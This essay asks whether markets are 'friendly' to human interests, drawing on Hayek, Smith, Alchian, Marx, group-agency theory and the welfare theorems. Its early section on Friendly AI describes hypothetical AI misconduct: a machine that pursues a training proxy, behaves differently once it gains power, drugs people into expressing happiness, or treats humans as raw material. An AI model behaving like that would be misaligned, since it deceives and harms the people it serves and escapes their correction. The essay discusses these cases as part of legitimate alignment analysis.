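# Whether markets are friendly or unfriendly to human interests

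## What it would mean to call a market friendly

A market is a set of exchanges among many buyers and sellers in which prices, rather than a common plan, coordinate what people do. Philosophers and economists have argued since at least the eighteenth century about whether markets are good for the people who depend on them. Defenders point to the wealth markets create and the freedom they give people to choose their own work. Critics point to poverty, instability and the loss of older social ties. Asking whether markets are friendly to human interests restates that question in newer terms, taken from research on artificial intelligence.

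Someone who buys a coffee on the way to work depends on a great many people she will never meet. The World Economic Forum's *From crop to cup* (2020) divides the journey from plant to cup into ten steps. More than 125 million people, including pickers, processors, exporters and roasters, rely on the supply chain for their daily income, according to *How much of your $6 coffee actually reaches the farmer?* in the University of Melbourne's magazine, *Pursuit*. Most Americans have never seen a coffee plant, according to FoodPrint's *Do you know where your coffee comes from?*. The buyer knows little about the people who supply her, few of them know anything about her, and no office assigns beans to her café.

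Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the classic account of how this is possible. The facts that a good economic plan would need, such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine stands idle, are scattered among the people who deal with them directly, and no central board could collect them all in time to use them. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin fails or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who have heard nothing of the cause then use less tin or switch to a substitute. The substitute becomes scarcer too, so its other users economise, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for the substitute. Tens of thousands of people change what they do in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful of them know why.

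There is a little mathematics behind the phrase "the right direction". Hayek gives the condition for the best use of resources: the rate at which one good can replace another at the margin must be the same in every use. Say that the last kilogram of tin is worth 30 dollars to a maker of solder and 20 dollars to a canner. Moving a kilogram from the canner to the solder maker would gain 10 dollars, so the existing arrangement wastes something. Now let both face a price of 25 dollars. The canner stops buying the kilograms that are worth less than that to him, the solder maker buys until her next kilogram is worth only 25, and no further transfer between them would gain anything. Neither needed to know that the other existed. ("Worth" here means what each is willing and able to pay, which is a different thing from need.)

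Hayek thought the adjustments were probably never perfect, and that the mechanism worked less well as prices became more rigid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* makes a stronger claim, that almost everyone whom such trade draws together ends up vastly better off. That may be true, but the tin example does not establish it. The example shows that prices coordinate people around whatever buyers are paying for, which they would do in a slave market as well as in a coffee market.

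### Markets, firms and the ownership of capital

Much of what people hold against "the market" concerns things that exist alongside it, such as firms and capitalism. A market economy is one in which markets coordinate most production and distribution, within law and alongside firms, families and states. A firm is an organisation that produces for sale and directs the people inside it mostly by instruction, as when a café manager tells a barista which order to make next. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013), Lisa Herzog describes the inside of a firm as typically hierarchical and bureaucratic, and for that reason thinks it misleading to speak of "pure" market economies. Capitalism is a market economy in which private owners hold most of the capital, meaning the buildings, machines and funds that production requires. Markets can exist without capitalism, and Herzog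 points to writers on market socialism who try to work out how.

These distinctions matter in assigning blame. A warehouse manager who refuses his staff a break is using authority inside a firm. A family that lives on inherited shares draws its income from owning capital. One could object to both and still want the price of coffee to move freely. But the market can still be partly to blame. If a firm that grants breaks loses its customers to a firm that refuses them, competition is part of the cause, and replacing the manager would change little. A useful test is whether the harm would persist under different managers and owners. If it would, it is reasonable to blame the market.

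### Where the word "friendly" comes from

The technical use of "friendly" began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that might one day exceed human intelligence while working at a non-profit then named the Singularity Institute. The institute's introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, added that the term refers to behaviour and does not imply any particular inner design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He also ruled out any method of making an AI friendly that works only while the machine is not very clever or believes something false, because it would fail as the machine improved.

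Nine years later, the definition had shifted toward an AI's motives. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) used "Friendly AI" for a machine with benevolent motivations that remain reliably stable while it improves itself. The paper's reason was that nobody can guarantee how an agent's dealings with the world will turn out, but it may be possible to check what the agent is trying to do. An engineer who inspected the chess computer Deep Blue could not have told that it would beat Kasparov, but might have seen that it searched for winning positions. Markets are nearly the reverse, since their results can be measured but it is doubtful that they have motives to inspect.

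In this literature, a machine can be unfriendly without hating anyone. Yudkowsky and his co-authors dismiss the robot rebellion of science fiction and locate the danger in scarcity, because human survival takes resources that a powerful machine might put to other uses. *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), quotes a version in economic terms, in which a machine bent on making paperclips treats a living person as an opportunity cost, namely the paperclips it could have made from her. The argument requires more than indifference, since the moon is indifferent to people and does them no harm. The machine must also have great power and a rival use for things that people need.

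Researchers call the difficulty of avoiding such an outcome the alignment problem. Alignment is agreement between what a system pursues or produces and what the people it affects want or need. The problem arises because nobody knows how to program a machine directly to want to help people. Developers instead train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they really want, such as whether people express approval of its answers. A machine that earns approval during training may have acquired the goal of helping, or some other goal that happened to earn approval. The two can look identical until the machine's circumstances change. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, which condenses a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a machine that gains more power than it had in training and drugs people so that they will express happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares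 think that developers will almost certainly fail to prevent this kind of divergence. Even if their forecast is too pessimistic, the problem remains. It is also not limited to machines, since a café profits both when a customer enjoys the coffee and when she merely cannot do without it.

### Three readings of "friendly"

The 2001 definition of Friendly AI was about conduct, while the 2010 definition covered motives and their stability. A market might do well on one of these standards and badly on another, so it helps to name them separately.

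Something is *friendly by aim* if people's good is one of its own goals. An eighteenth-century physician who bled a feverish patient was friendly by aim because he wanted her to recover, even though bleeding often made patients worse.

Something is *friendly by tendency* if, under stated conditions, it regularly leaves people better off, whether or not it has goals. The bacteria in a healthy gut, for example, help digest food and make vitamins for their host, though nobody supposes that they mean well. But if the gut wall tears, the same bacteria can kill the host.

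The bacteria lack *robust* friendliness, which means continuing to leave people better off when conditions change, for instance when the system grows stronger or needs people less. A daughter who goes on looking after her father when he has nothing left to give her meets this standard. Yudkowsky drew much the same distinction in discussing alliances. Any agent, whatever its goals, has reason to cooperate with rough equals who own something it wants or who could hurt it, but that reason lapses once they are no longer anywhere near its equals. Human friendship often continues after the advantage is gone. He argued that a machine would have this kind of attachment only if its builders deliberately gave it one, because the logic of mutual benefit does not produce it.

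However, something can be robust without having an aim. The ozone layer has none, yet it screens people from ultraviolet light whether or not they can offer anything in return. Chlorofluorocarbons still damaged it, which suggests that anyone who claims robustness should list the changes the claim covers.

Whether a market could be friendly in its aims depends on whether it is an agent, meaning a system organised to hold goals and representations of the world and to use those representations to pursue its goals. Most defences of markets do not require markets to be agents. Adam Smith, for example, remarked that we do not owe our dinner to the benevolence of the butcher. His claim is about what markets tend to do, and it does not rely on kindly motives, at least on the trader's side. Such a claim depends heavily on the conditions attached to it, which the theorems of welfare economics try to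 specify.

### Whose idea of "better off"

All three readings depend on what makes people better off, and there are at least three accounts of that. On the preference account, a person does well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Economists mostly use this account in their models and take her preferences as given. On the well-being account, she does well when her life contains good things such as health, enjoyment and company, whether or not she would have chosen them. On the third account, how well she does depends on her freedom and her standing among others, that is, on whether anyone has her in their power and whether people treat her as an equal.

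Suppose a woman smokes a pack a day. Every morning she would rather have the cigarettes than the money, so on the simplest version of the preference account, every sale is a gain. But she may also wish that she did not want to smoke. Herzog reports the worry that markets shift people's wants towards whatever sells at a profit and away from the wants they would choose on reflection, which David George called "preference pollution". If her reflective wish is what matters, the preference account counts against the sale.

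On the well-being account, the case against the cigarette market is more direct, because smoking shortens lives and it would take a good deal of pleasure to make up for that. On the accounts based on freedom and standing, the answer depends on the smoker's history, even though sales and prices could be identical in either case. If she began at thirty, knew the risks and could stop, a ban would treat her as a child. If she began at fourteen and the manufacturer adjusted the nicotine to keep her buying, the manufacturer has a hold over her, even though nobody forces her to buy.

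Two people can agree on every fact about the cigarette market and still disagree about whether it is friendly, because they may hold different accounts of friendliness. Each account has a weakness. The preference account defers to people's own judgement, so it has trouble with tastes that sellers created. The well-being account requires somebody to decide what makes another person's life go well. The equal-standing account explains why many people object to the sale of votes even when buyer and seller both gain, but it is less help in judging whether a market feeds people.

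### Friendly compared with what

According to Pursuit, coffee growers receive roughly 7 to 15 per cent of the retail price of a cup, and often far less where intermediaries take the margin. On a cup that sells for six Australian dollars, the grower might get 40 cents. This share alone cannot show that the market is unfriendly to growers, because the rest of the price has to cover costs such as roasting, rent and wages, and the amount a grower receives depends on the retail price as well as the share. The same article reports that in many coffee-growing countries people consider owning and working a coffee farm a good living, presumably compared with the other work available.

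Every verdict on a market contains such a comparison, stated or not. Hayek compared markets with central planning and concluded that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain features valued even by critics of the price system, above all the individual's freedom to choose a pursuit and use his or her own knowledge in it. His conclusion doesn't rule out a future design, and it doesn't cover arrangements older than either planning or modern markets. The economic historian Karl Polanyi, whose classification Herzog uses, classed markets alongside reciprocal giving, redistribution by a central authority, and production for one's own use. A coffee-growing family that went back to feeding itself from its land would no longer depend on the world coffee price, but it would bear the full risk of a bad harvest. For most practical purposes, though, the relevant comparison is with the same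 market under other rules, for instance with more buyers competing for the crop or with a guaranteed minimum price.

A comparison between markets and their alternatives should be equally realistic about both. As Herzog says, it proves nothing to compare a market full of unequal power with an ideal bureaucracy, or a market of perfectly rational traders with a corrupt bureaucracy. When critics blame markets for using up natural resources, defenders often answer that the real problem is missing property rights, because people would have to pay to use a resource that somebody owned. Sometimes that is right, and sometimes bargaining among all the people affected would cost too much for ownership to help. But no market runs without property law, courts and some trust, so a defender who credits the market with benefits that these institutions make possible cannot fairly blame the institutions for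 all the harms.

Herzog doubts that much can be said about the value of markets in general, because rules and circumstances differ so much from one market to another. Critics of markets are not the only ones to make this point. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski singled it out as particularly useful in *New Stanford Encyclopedia Entry on Markets*, written for the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. Markets in coffee, mortgages, labour and kidneys differ in how much the buyers know and how desperate the sellers are, and the philosopher Debra Satz treats such differences as grounds for limiting some markets and leaving others alone. Some general claims do hold, such as Hayek's about the economy of knowledge, because they rest on a feature that all markets with flexible prices share. A claim that a market is friendly by tendency usually has to be narrower. One example, which could be checked, is that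 under present trade rules, selling coffee leaves growers in a given district with better health and higher incomes than growing their own food would.

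## Whether a market has aims of its own

Financial journalists write that the bond market wants higher interest rates, or that the markets are nervous about an election. Taken literally, these sentences give a set of exchanges wants and fears. If a market really had wants, people's good might be among them, and the market could then be friendly by aim. The usual argument against this possibility has two premises:

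1. Only an agent has aims of its own.
2. A market is not an agent.

It follows that no market has aims of its own, and so no market is friendly or unfriendly by aim.

If a thing has an aim of its own, the aim has to show in what the thing does when something goes wrong. Corkscrews and hearts might seem to be counterexamples to the claim that only agents have aims, since a corkscrew is for opening bottles and a heart is for pumping blood, yet neither is an agent. But the corkscrew's purpose belongs to the people who make and use it. When the cork crumbles, the corkscrew does nothing, and the person holding it reaches for a knife. On the account of agency that dominates this debate, anything that corrects its failures flexibly enough is an agent, so the claim that only agents have aims is close to true by definition. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that a market is not an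 agent.

### The test of the tidying robot

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains agency with a simple robot that keeps the bottles, cups and glasses on a table upright. Its receptors scan the tabletop, and when they register a bottle on its side, the robot rolls to the bottle and stands it up. The robot's goal is for everything on the table to stand upright, and it acts when something doesn't. Its internal states track where each object is and how it lies, and they guide what the robot does. It can right different objects in different places, such as a tall bottle at the far edge or a cup close by. A weighted toy also rocks back up when a child knocks it over, but gravity rights it, and nothing inside the toy registers that it has fallen.

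Pettit's co-author Christian List points out in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014) that this kind of agency does not require flesh or consciousness, so a sophisticated robot or a suitably organised group of people can qualify.

Now suppose a mine closes and tin becomes scarce. At the old price of 25 dollars a kilogram, manufacturers want 1,000 tonnes and sellers have only 900. The price climbs, manufacturers economise, some sellers bring out old stock, and at 28 dollars both amounts come to 930 tonnes. A standard textbook model makes the price change in proportion to the shortage:

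dp/dt = k [D(p) − S(p)], with k > 0

Here p is the price, D(p) is the amount buyers want at that price, and S(p) is the amount sellers offer. The price rises while demand exceeds supply and falls while supply exceeds demand. Departures from the balance of demand and supply therefore set off changes that restore it, which makes the balance look like a goal.

However, an equation of much the same form describes water settling to one level in two connected tanks, and nobody thinks the water has a goal. The robot differs from the water because some of its states have the function of recording how the bottles lie, others have the function of specifying how they should lie, and the robot acts on the difference. The price of tin carries information about scarcity, so perhaps it is a sort of representation, but nothing in the market holds a target and compares the price with it. The solder maker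 watches her costs and the mine owner watches his revenue, and supply comes to match demand although neither is trying to bring that about.

Pettit takes the same view of the bond market, which he regards as only a network of traders. As Lars Moen notes in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), Pettit accepts that calling the bond market an agent is a metaphor, but he insists that some other groups, such as well-organised companies, really are agents.

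One difficulty for this verdict is that agency may require very little. List allows that a thermostat might count as a trivial agent, with something like a belief and a desire about the temperature. A slightly looser standard could count the balance of supply and demand as an aim of the tin market. Markets would then have aims, but this would not make them friendly, because the aim would not be to do people good. A grain market can fully reach balance while people starve, because those who have run out of money no longer add to demand.

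The lack of anyone in charge, though, doesn't by itself show that a market is not an agent. A swarm of honeybees looking for a nest has no leader either. Scouts inspect hollow trees and dance longer for the better ones, other scouts go to look, and when enough of them have gathered at one tree, the whole swarm flies there. The swarm compares sites and then acts on the comparison as a unit, so it is much more like the robot than the tin market is.

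*Is the Invisible Hand an agent?*, a LessWrong forum post written with help from ChatGPT, proposes looser criteria for agency: whether a thing persists and adapts, whether its past shapes its later behaviour, whether different interventions provoke different structured responses, and whether it recovers from disruption. Markets do well on all of these. When a government caps a price, queues form, quality falls and buyers offer side payments. When it bans a trade, the trade moves to intermediaries and informal sellers. The author leaves open whether the market is an agent. A river would pass the same tests, since its channel preserves the effects of earlier floods, it reacts differently to a dam and to a levee, and after a blockage it takes another route to the sea. Individual motives alone can also explain the response to a price cap, because a tenant who would have paid more for a flat still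 has the money, and the landlord still wants it.

### What "the market expects" can mean

A journalist who writes that the markets expect Apple's shares to fall may still be reporting a fact. List distinguishes three kinds of attitude that people ascribe to groups. An *aggregate* attitude is an observer's summary of what individuals think, such as the average or majority view. A *common* attitude is one that everyone in the group holds and believes the others hold, and everyone believes that the others believe this, and so on. A *corporate* attitude is one that the group itself holds as an agent.

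List classes the expectation about Apple's shares as an aggregate attitude. Traders reveal it by buying and selling, without being surveyed. His main example is the Iowa Presidential Election Market, in which people trade bets on American elections. A Democratic bet pays one dollar if the Democrat wins and nothing otherwise. A trader who gave Barack Obama a 0.6 chance of winning in 2012 would value the bet at 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $0, or 60 cents. If she were indifferent to risk, she would buy below that price and sell above it. An observer can therefore read a market price of 60 cents as a collective estimate that Obama had a 60 per cent chance of winning. The price fell when people thought he had done worse than Mitt Romney in their first televised debate. This estimate is only approximate, since traders also bet on what they think other traders will believe.

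Prices in such a market can look like the work of a single careful reasoner. If a bet on a Democratic victory costs 60 cents and a bet against it costs 35, anyone can buy both for 95 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. Traders who notice this keep buying until the two prices add up to a dollar, just as a rational person's probabilities add up to one. List treats this coherence as a byproduct of the search for profit, since there is no general requirement that aggregate attitudes be consistent. Often they are inconsistent. Economists have proved, for instance, that the total demand of many consistent shoppers need not look like that of one consistent chooser.

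Sometimes traders hold a common attitude as well. If the head of a central bank announces on live television that interest rates will rise, every bond trader expects the rise and knows that the others expect it too. Currencies depend on such attitudes, since people accept a banknote partly because they believe others will accept it from them. *Why are markets social groups?* (2024) goes further and describes transactions as collective actions. On its account, people in a market share a readiness to trade with partners they have not yet identified, and this may be enough to make a market a social group. That may be right, but on List's account a group can hold common attitudes without being an agent, as speakers of a language do when they all take a word to mean the same thing.

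The market itself would hold an expectation only on the corporate reading, which would require it to form a view and then act on that view. The Iowa market arguably formed a view about Obama, but it did not act on it. A campaign manager who read the price might have moved money into another state, but she would have made that decision, not the market.

### Ends that nobody intends

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith discusses merchants who prefer to invest at home because they can keep a closer eye on their money there. A merchant who looks for the most valuable use of his capital adds what he can to his society's annual revenue, though he intends only his own gain. Smith writes that an invisible hand leads him "to promote an end which was no part of his intention".

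Smith's reasoning does not require anyone else, such as Providence or the market itself, to have intended the result, though the word "end" can suggest it. A society's revenue is made up of what its members produce, so a merchant who produces something more valuable normally increases the total. Smith calls the increase an end because his readers would want it, just as a walker might say that a fallen tree serves as a bridge. He also claims only that merchants *frequently* serve society in this way.

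The absence of a common end is central to Hayek's account of markets. *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964) contrasts an organisation, whose parts somebody arranges according to a plan, with a spontaneous order, which forms as the parts respond to their surroundings under common rules. A chemist cannot build a crystal by placing the molecules one at a time, but she can create the conditions in which one will form. Hayek thought that legislators, similarly, can influence a market's general character by enforcing rules of property and contract, but cannot fix who will produce what. The resulting order supplies "general facilities which unknown individuals may use for their own ends".

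In later work Hayek called the market order a "catallaxy", because he thought the word "economy" belonged to a household or a firm, which has a single ranking of aims. A market is more like a road network, which nurses can use to get to work and burglars can use to get to empty houses, but which has no destination of its own. But an order without aims can still favour some people's aims over others', as roads favour people who own cars.

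Hayek did not think an order was good merely because nobody had designed it. Most people prefer a larger income for the same effort, but he wrote that this regularity alone does not ensure a beneficent order. People must also follow certain rules of morals and law, and an organisation must enforce some of those rules. A parliament may write a competition law to lower prices for consumers, and markets under that law may then serve this aim, but the aim is still parliament's.

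### Survival, profit and the growth of capital

The economist Armen Alchian gave a reason to think that markets nevertheless push in a particular direction. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he objected to economists' common assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that managers in an uncertain world cannot know which choice will bring the largest profit, so the assumption does not help them decide what to do. He also argued that economists could do without it, because firms that take in more than they spend survive and firms that keep making losses disappear, whatever their owners intended.

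Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might praise their foresight. If someone then moved the petrol to another road, some of the drivers stranded there could set off again, and the pattern of traffic would change even though no driver had changed his route. None of the drivers needed to understand why the traffic flowed where it did. Similarly, a café owner may roast her beans dark only because her grandmother did. If the neighbourhood happens to like dark coffee, her café will be among those still open in ten years.

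In Alchian's account, a firm passes this filter if it makes any profit at all, even by luck, so the survivors need not be the best possible firms. The filter also does not favour firms that benefit their customers over firms that merely keep them buying.

Karl Marx thought that something in a capitalist economy does behave like a subject, namely capital. In *Capital* (1867), he contrasted two sequences of exchange. A peasant sells corn for money and uses the money to buy clothes, which Marx wrote as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The sequence has done its job once the peasant has something to wear. A merchant begins with money, buys a commodity and sells it for more money, which Marx wrote as M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM. In his example, the merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. He ends with the same kind of thing he began with, only more of it, so he can put the £110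 through the sequence again, and nothing in the sequence supplies a reason to stop. Marx called value in this process an "automatic subject" that expands itself, and he called the capitalist capital personified. (He also held that competition compels capitalists to behave in this way.)

If Marx meant this literally, capital fails the test of the robot. A merchant keeps accounts, notices a loss and buys something else next time, but capital as a whole does none of this. The formula does describe a pursuit with no upper limit, and reasoning like Alchian's explains how such a pursuit could spread even though capital has no aims of its own. Suppose two heirs receive £100 each and both earn 5 per cent a year. One spends the return and the other reinvests it. After fifty years the spender still has £100, while the reinvestor has about £1,147, or 92 per cent of their joint fortune. Most of the capital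 has ended up with the heir who wanted it to grow, so someone who looked only at the capital might mistake his aim for its own.

Marx's formula, M–C–M′, applies to capitalism more than to markets in general, since a peasant who sells corn to buy clothes also trades in a market. A society of peasants and craftsmen who sold only to buy could have many markets but very little trade of the kind Marx's formula describes.

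### Aims, functions, selected tendencies and effects

Much of the confusion about the purposes of markets comes from mixing up four things. An *aim* is a goal that a system holds and pursues using its own representations, as the robot does. A *function* is what something is for, either because somebody designed it to do that or because it persists by doing it. The heart's function is to pump blood, since animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. A *selected tendency* is a pattern that a population shows because the members that lacked it have dropped out. When a builder shakes gravel through a sieve, only large stones remain in it, even though stones have no aims. A *mere effect* is any other result, such as the thump of a heartbeat.

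Smith's example of the merchant shows an effect, which can be regular and very valuable without being anybody's aim. Alchian shows a selected tendency towards profit among surviving firms. He also expected firms to copy the practices of profitable rivals, and where they do, those practices have something closer to a function. If cafés adopt loyalty cards because cards have made money for other cafés, then the cards are for making money. Marx's formula describes an aim of investors and companies and, when combined with competition, a selected tendency in capital. None of these arguments shows that the market itself has an aim.

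A market might still have the function of benefiting people. If a government keeps a market open because it makes people richer, and would otherwise close or reform it, then the benefit helps explain why the market exists, just as pumping blood helps explain why hearts exist. That would partly support calling the market friendly by tendency, because the government would step in if the benefits failed. But the people whose benefit keeps a market going may be a small, well-connected group, so one would have to find out who they are in each case.

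### Companies, stock exchanges and kidneys

Companies are the strongest candidates for agency in a market economy, but even their agency is disputed. The three directors of a café company might agree to open a second branch if and only if the rent is affordable and the district has enough customers.

| Director | Is the rent affordable? | Are there enough customers? | Open the branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
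| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions that together justify opening the branch, and a majority opposes opening it. If the directors vote only on the conditions, the company will open a branch that two of the three oppose. List and Pettit proved that, apart from dictatorship, no procedure that meets certain basic conditions of fair representation can guarantee consistent group judgements. A group that needs to be consistent must therefore sometimes adopt a judgement that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that such a judgement belongs to the group itself, and that the group is a real agent.

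Moen accepts the proof but not the conclusion, and he regards group agents as useful fictions. He holds that an explanation should attribute no more mind to a system than it needs to, and he thinks the directors' own choices explain everything in this case. Whoever decides whether they vote on the conditions or on the branch can decide the outcome. The directors can also vote strategically. If B and C care most about stopping the branch, B can say that the rent is too high and C can say that there are too few customers, although neither believes what they are saying. Both conditions then fail and the branch does not open. If they care more that the company agrees with them about the condition they believe is met, they will vote sincerely and the branch will open. Moen adds a case in which all three members of a group believe something but the group rejects it, because two of them misreport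 their view. Anyone who treated that group as a single mind would see only an inexplicable mistake.

His examples show that one can misunderstand a company by ignoring the people in it, but they seem less decisive when the company is large and has settled procedures. A buyer at a supermarket chain, and later her successor, may follow a purchasing policy written by people who have since left. Someone predicting the chain's orders would do better to learn the policy than to get to know the buyer. Moen could reply that the policy lasts only because employees have their own reasons to follow it. That is true, but the policy is still the better guide to what the chain will do.

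Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, takes a position between these two. Corver thinks that groups can be agents, but that we should judge what a group believes or wants mainly by the states of mind of the members who take part in its internal processes. An investigator would find people in the supermarket chain who understand themselves to be carrying out the chain's plans, but nobody in the tin market who was carrying out the market's plans.

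Both sides of the dispute over whether companies are agents can accept that a market is not one. List and Pettit think agency takes more organisation than a bond market has, and Moen thinks no group is an agent. The dispute matters for companies, though. If List and Pettit are right, a company could itself have friendly or unfriendly aims, and writers who liken large companies to superintelligences are at least comparing agents with agents. If Moen is right, only the people in the company can have such aims.

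A stock exchange is a harder case because the name covers both the trading and the company that runs it. Traders want to make money, but the trading as a whole has no aim. The operators want trading to be orderly. American exchanges have a rule, in force for most of the trading day, that suspends trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. The operators monitor a condition and act when it fails, much as the robot does. Trading can still be orderly at prices that ruin a great many savers.

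Designers can also give a market a purpose. List notes that prediction markets may be good at drawing out information scattered among many people, and an organisation might set one up to do that. The market would then have a function, even if its traders only wanted to win money from each other.

Kidney exchanges have a more obviously benevolent purpose. A woman needs a kidney and her husband would give her one, but their blood groups do not match. Another couple has the opposite problem, so each husband could give a kidney to the other's wife. An exchange collects such pairs, and a computer program searches for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants, or the highest total on some medical scale. Economists who design these schemes call them markets, but they have no prices, and American law forbids payment for the organs, so they are not markets in the sense used here. They come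 about as close as any system of exchange to being friendly by aim, but the aim belongs to the doctors and economists who set up the exchange and revise its rules, and the participating hospitals have aims of their own. The economists Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth pointed out that a hospital can gain by matching its easy pairs itself and submitting only the difficult ones. When hospitals do this, fewer patients overall may get a kidney, even though the program still searches for as many transplants as it can find.

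## Whose wants a competitive market serves

Nobody sets a goal for the market for bread, as designers do for a kidney exchange. Yet economists have proved that, under certain conditions, trade leads to an allocation (a full list of who ends up with what) that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This result, the first welfare theorem, is probably the most exact argument that markets tend to be friendly to human interests. The strength of that argument depends on the conditions and on what "better off" leaves out.

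### The first welfare theorem

The theorem is about competitive equilibrium, in which everyone faces the same prices and treats them as beyond their control. Each person buys the bundle of goods she likes best among those she can afford, each firm chooses its most profitable plan, and supply meets demand. The theorem also assumes that nobody is ever completely satisfied, so that close to any bundle there is another that the person would like slightly better. Peter Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, calls these assumptions extraordinarily weak.

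However, "equilibrium" here assumes several conditions. There must be a market for everything people care about, including future deliveries and harm to third parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds equal access to information and the absence of one-sided bargaining power, and notes that the strict conditions never hold in practice. Even if they did hold, the theorem would have important limits.

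The proof is short. Suppose a critic proposes a different allocation, in which Maria would be better off and nobody would be worse off. Maria's new bundle must cost more than her old one at the going prices, because otherwise she could have afforded it and would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as the old one. If somebody's cost less, she could have bought it and spent the change on something she liked even better. Write p for the prices, xᵢ for what person i has now, and yᵢ for what the critic would give her. Adding up over everyone gives

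Σ p·yᵢ > Σ p·xᵢ

The right-hand side is the value of everything the economy has, including what its firms produce. The firms have chosen the most valuable plans available at these prices, so no other feasible plan could be worth more. The critic's allocation would therefore use more than the economy has.

This last step compares two totals, so it only works if both are finite. Hammond points out that a competitive outcome can be inefficient in an economy with an endless succession of generations.

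The proof holds however much money Maria has and however she came by it. Hammond gives the example of a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps his slaves alive. This arrangement is efficient if no slave could gain without someone else losing. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, made the same point about a society in which the poor live in agony that nobody can relieve "without cutting into the ecstasy of the affluent".

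The theorem also assumes that people are better off when they get more of what they prefer. Hammond observes that most governments reject this assumption in some cases, since they suppress the trade in narcotics and make children go to school.

Only preferences that people can pay to satisfy affect the outcome. A man with nothing to sell can afford only the empty bundle, so that is the best he can afford, however much he wants bread. In a note to *The Moral Standing of the Market* (1985), Sen remarks that although Smith's butcher did not aim to provide our dinner, we presumably aimed to get it. The market coordinates aims like these, but it fulfils them only for people who have money.

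### Who gets the large weights

Many allocations are Pareto efficient, including very equal and very unequal ones. *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), by the economist Takashi Negishi, describes the one that a market reaches. A person's utility is a number that is higher the more she likes what she has, and her welfare weight fixes how much her well-being counts. Negishi proved that, if extra goods never add more utility than earlier ones did, every competitive equilibrium maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, each multiplied by that person's welfare weight. The weight is inversely proportional to her marginal utility of income, the amount by which one more dollar would raise her utility.

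A shopper adjusts her spending until the last dollar spent on bread adds as much to her utility as the last dollar spent on anything else. If that amount is λᵢ and a loaf costs p dollars, her last loaf adds λᵢp to her utility. A planner maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities would move loaves around until each person's weight times λᵢp was the same for everyone. The market's allocation already meets this condition if each weight is proportional to 1/λᵢ. Another dollar adds little to a rich person's utility, so her λᵢ is low and her weight is high.

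Suppose that Rosa and Tom share 100 units of a single good, that each has utility ln x from x units, and that Rosa owns 90 per cent of the wealth. With only one good they have nothing to trade, so Rosa consumes 90 units and Tom 10. (If there were many goods and they had the same tastes of this kind, Rosa would end up with 90 per cent of each.) This outcome maximises

0.9 ln x₁ + 0.1 ln x₂, subject to x₁ + x₂ = 100

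At the maximum, a small transfer from one to the other must leave the sum unchanged, so 0.9/x₁ = 0.1/x₂. x₁ is therefore nine times x₂, which gives Rosa 90 and Tom 10. With equal weights, the condition is 1/x₁ = 1/x₂, and each gets 50. At the market outcome, another unit would add 1/10 to Tom's utility and only 1/90 to Rosa's, but his weight is a ninth of hers.

Negishi set out to prove that an equilibrium exists, but his method also shows where the weights come from. It starts with equal weights, which give Tom and Rosa 50 units each. Tom's 50 units cost more than he can pay, so his weight is lowered. Rosa's cost less than she can pay, so hers is raised. The adjustment ends when each person's bundle costs exactly what that person can pay, which happens at weights of 0.9 for Rosa and 0.1 for Tom. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2018)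 reads the welfare theorem as a kind of alignment, and likewise notes that someone who starts with little has a low weight in what the market maximises.

The ratio of nine to one depends on the choice of ln x as the utility function, so one should not read too much into it. If utility were √x, the same split of 90 and 10 would imply weights of 3 to 1, and if it were −1/x, they would be 81 to 1. Someone who denies that we can compare one person's utility with another's may regard all these numbers as only a mathematical device. Also, under Negishi's assumptions every efficient allocation maximises some weighted sum, whether it results from a market, a planner or theft. A market is distinctive because it makes people's weights depend on the value of what they own, including their labour. If Tom trained as a surgeon, for example, his weight would rise even though he would be no more able to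 enjoy bread than before.

### Whether the weighted sum is a goal

Negishi's sum is at most an "as if" goal. An observer can describe a market's outcome as if maximising the sum were its goal, just as an observer could describe the level at which water settles in two connected tanks as the water's goal. The sum is also a less stable description than the example of Rosa and Tom suggests.

In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the consistent behaviour of individual shoppers implies very little about a whole market. Excess demand, the gap between what people want to buy and what they want to sell, varies continuously with prices and does not change if every price doubles. Its total value across all goods is zero, because people pay for what they buy out of what they sell. Apart from complications when a price is close to zero, any pattern with these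 properties could be the excess demand of some economy of perfectly consistent consumers.

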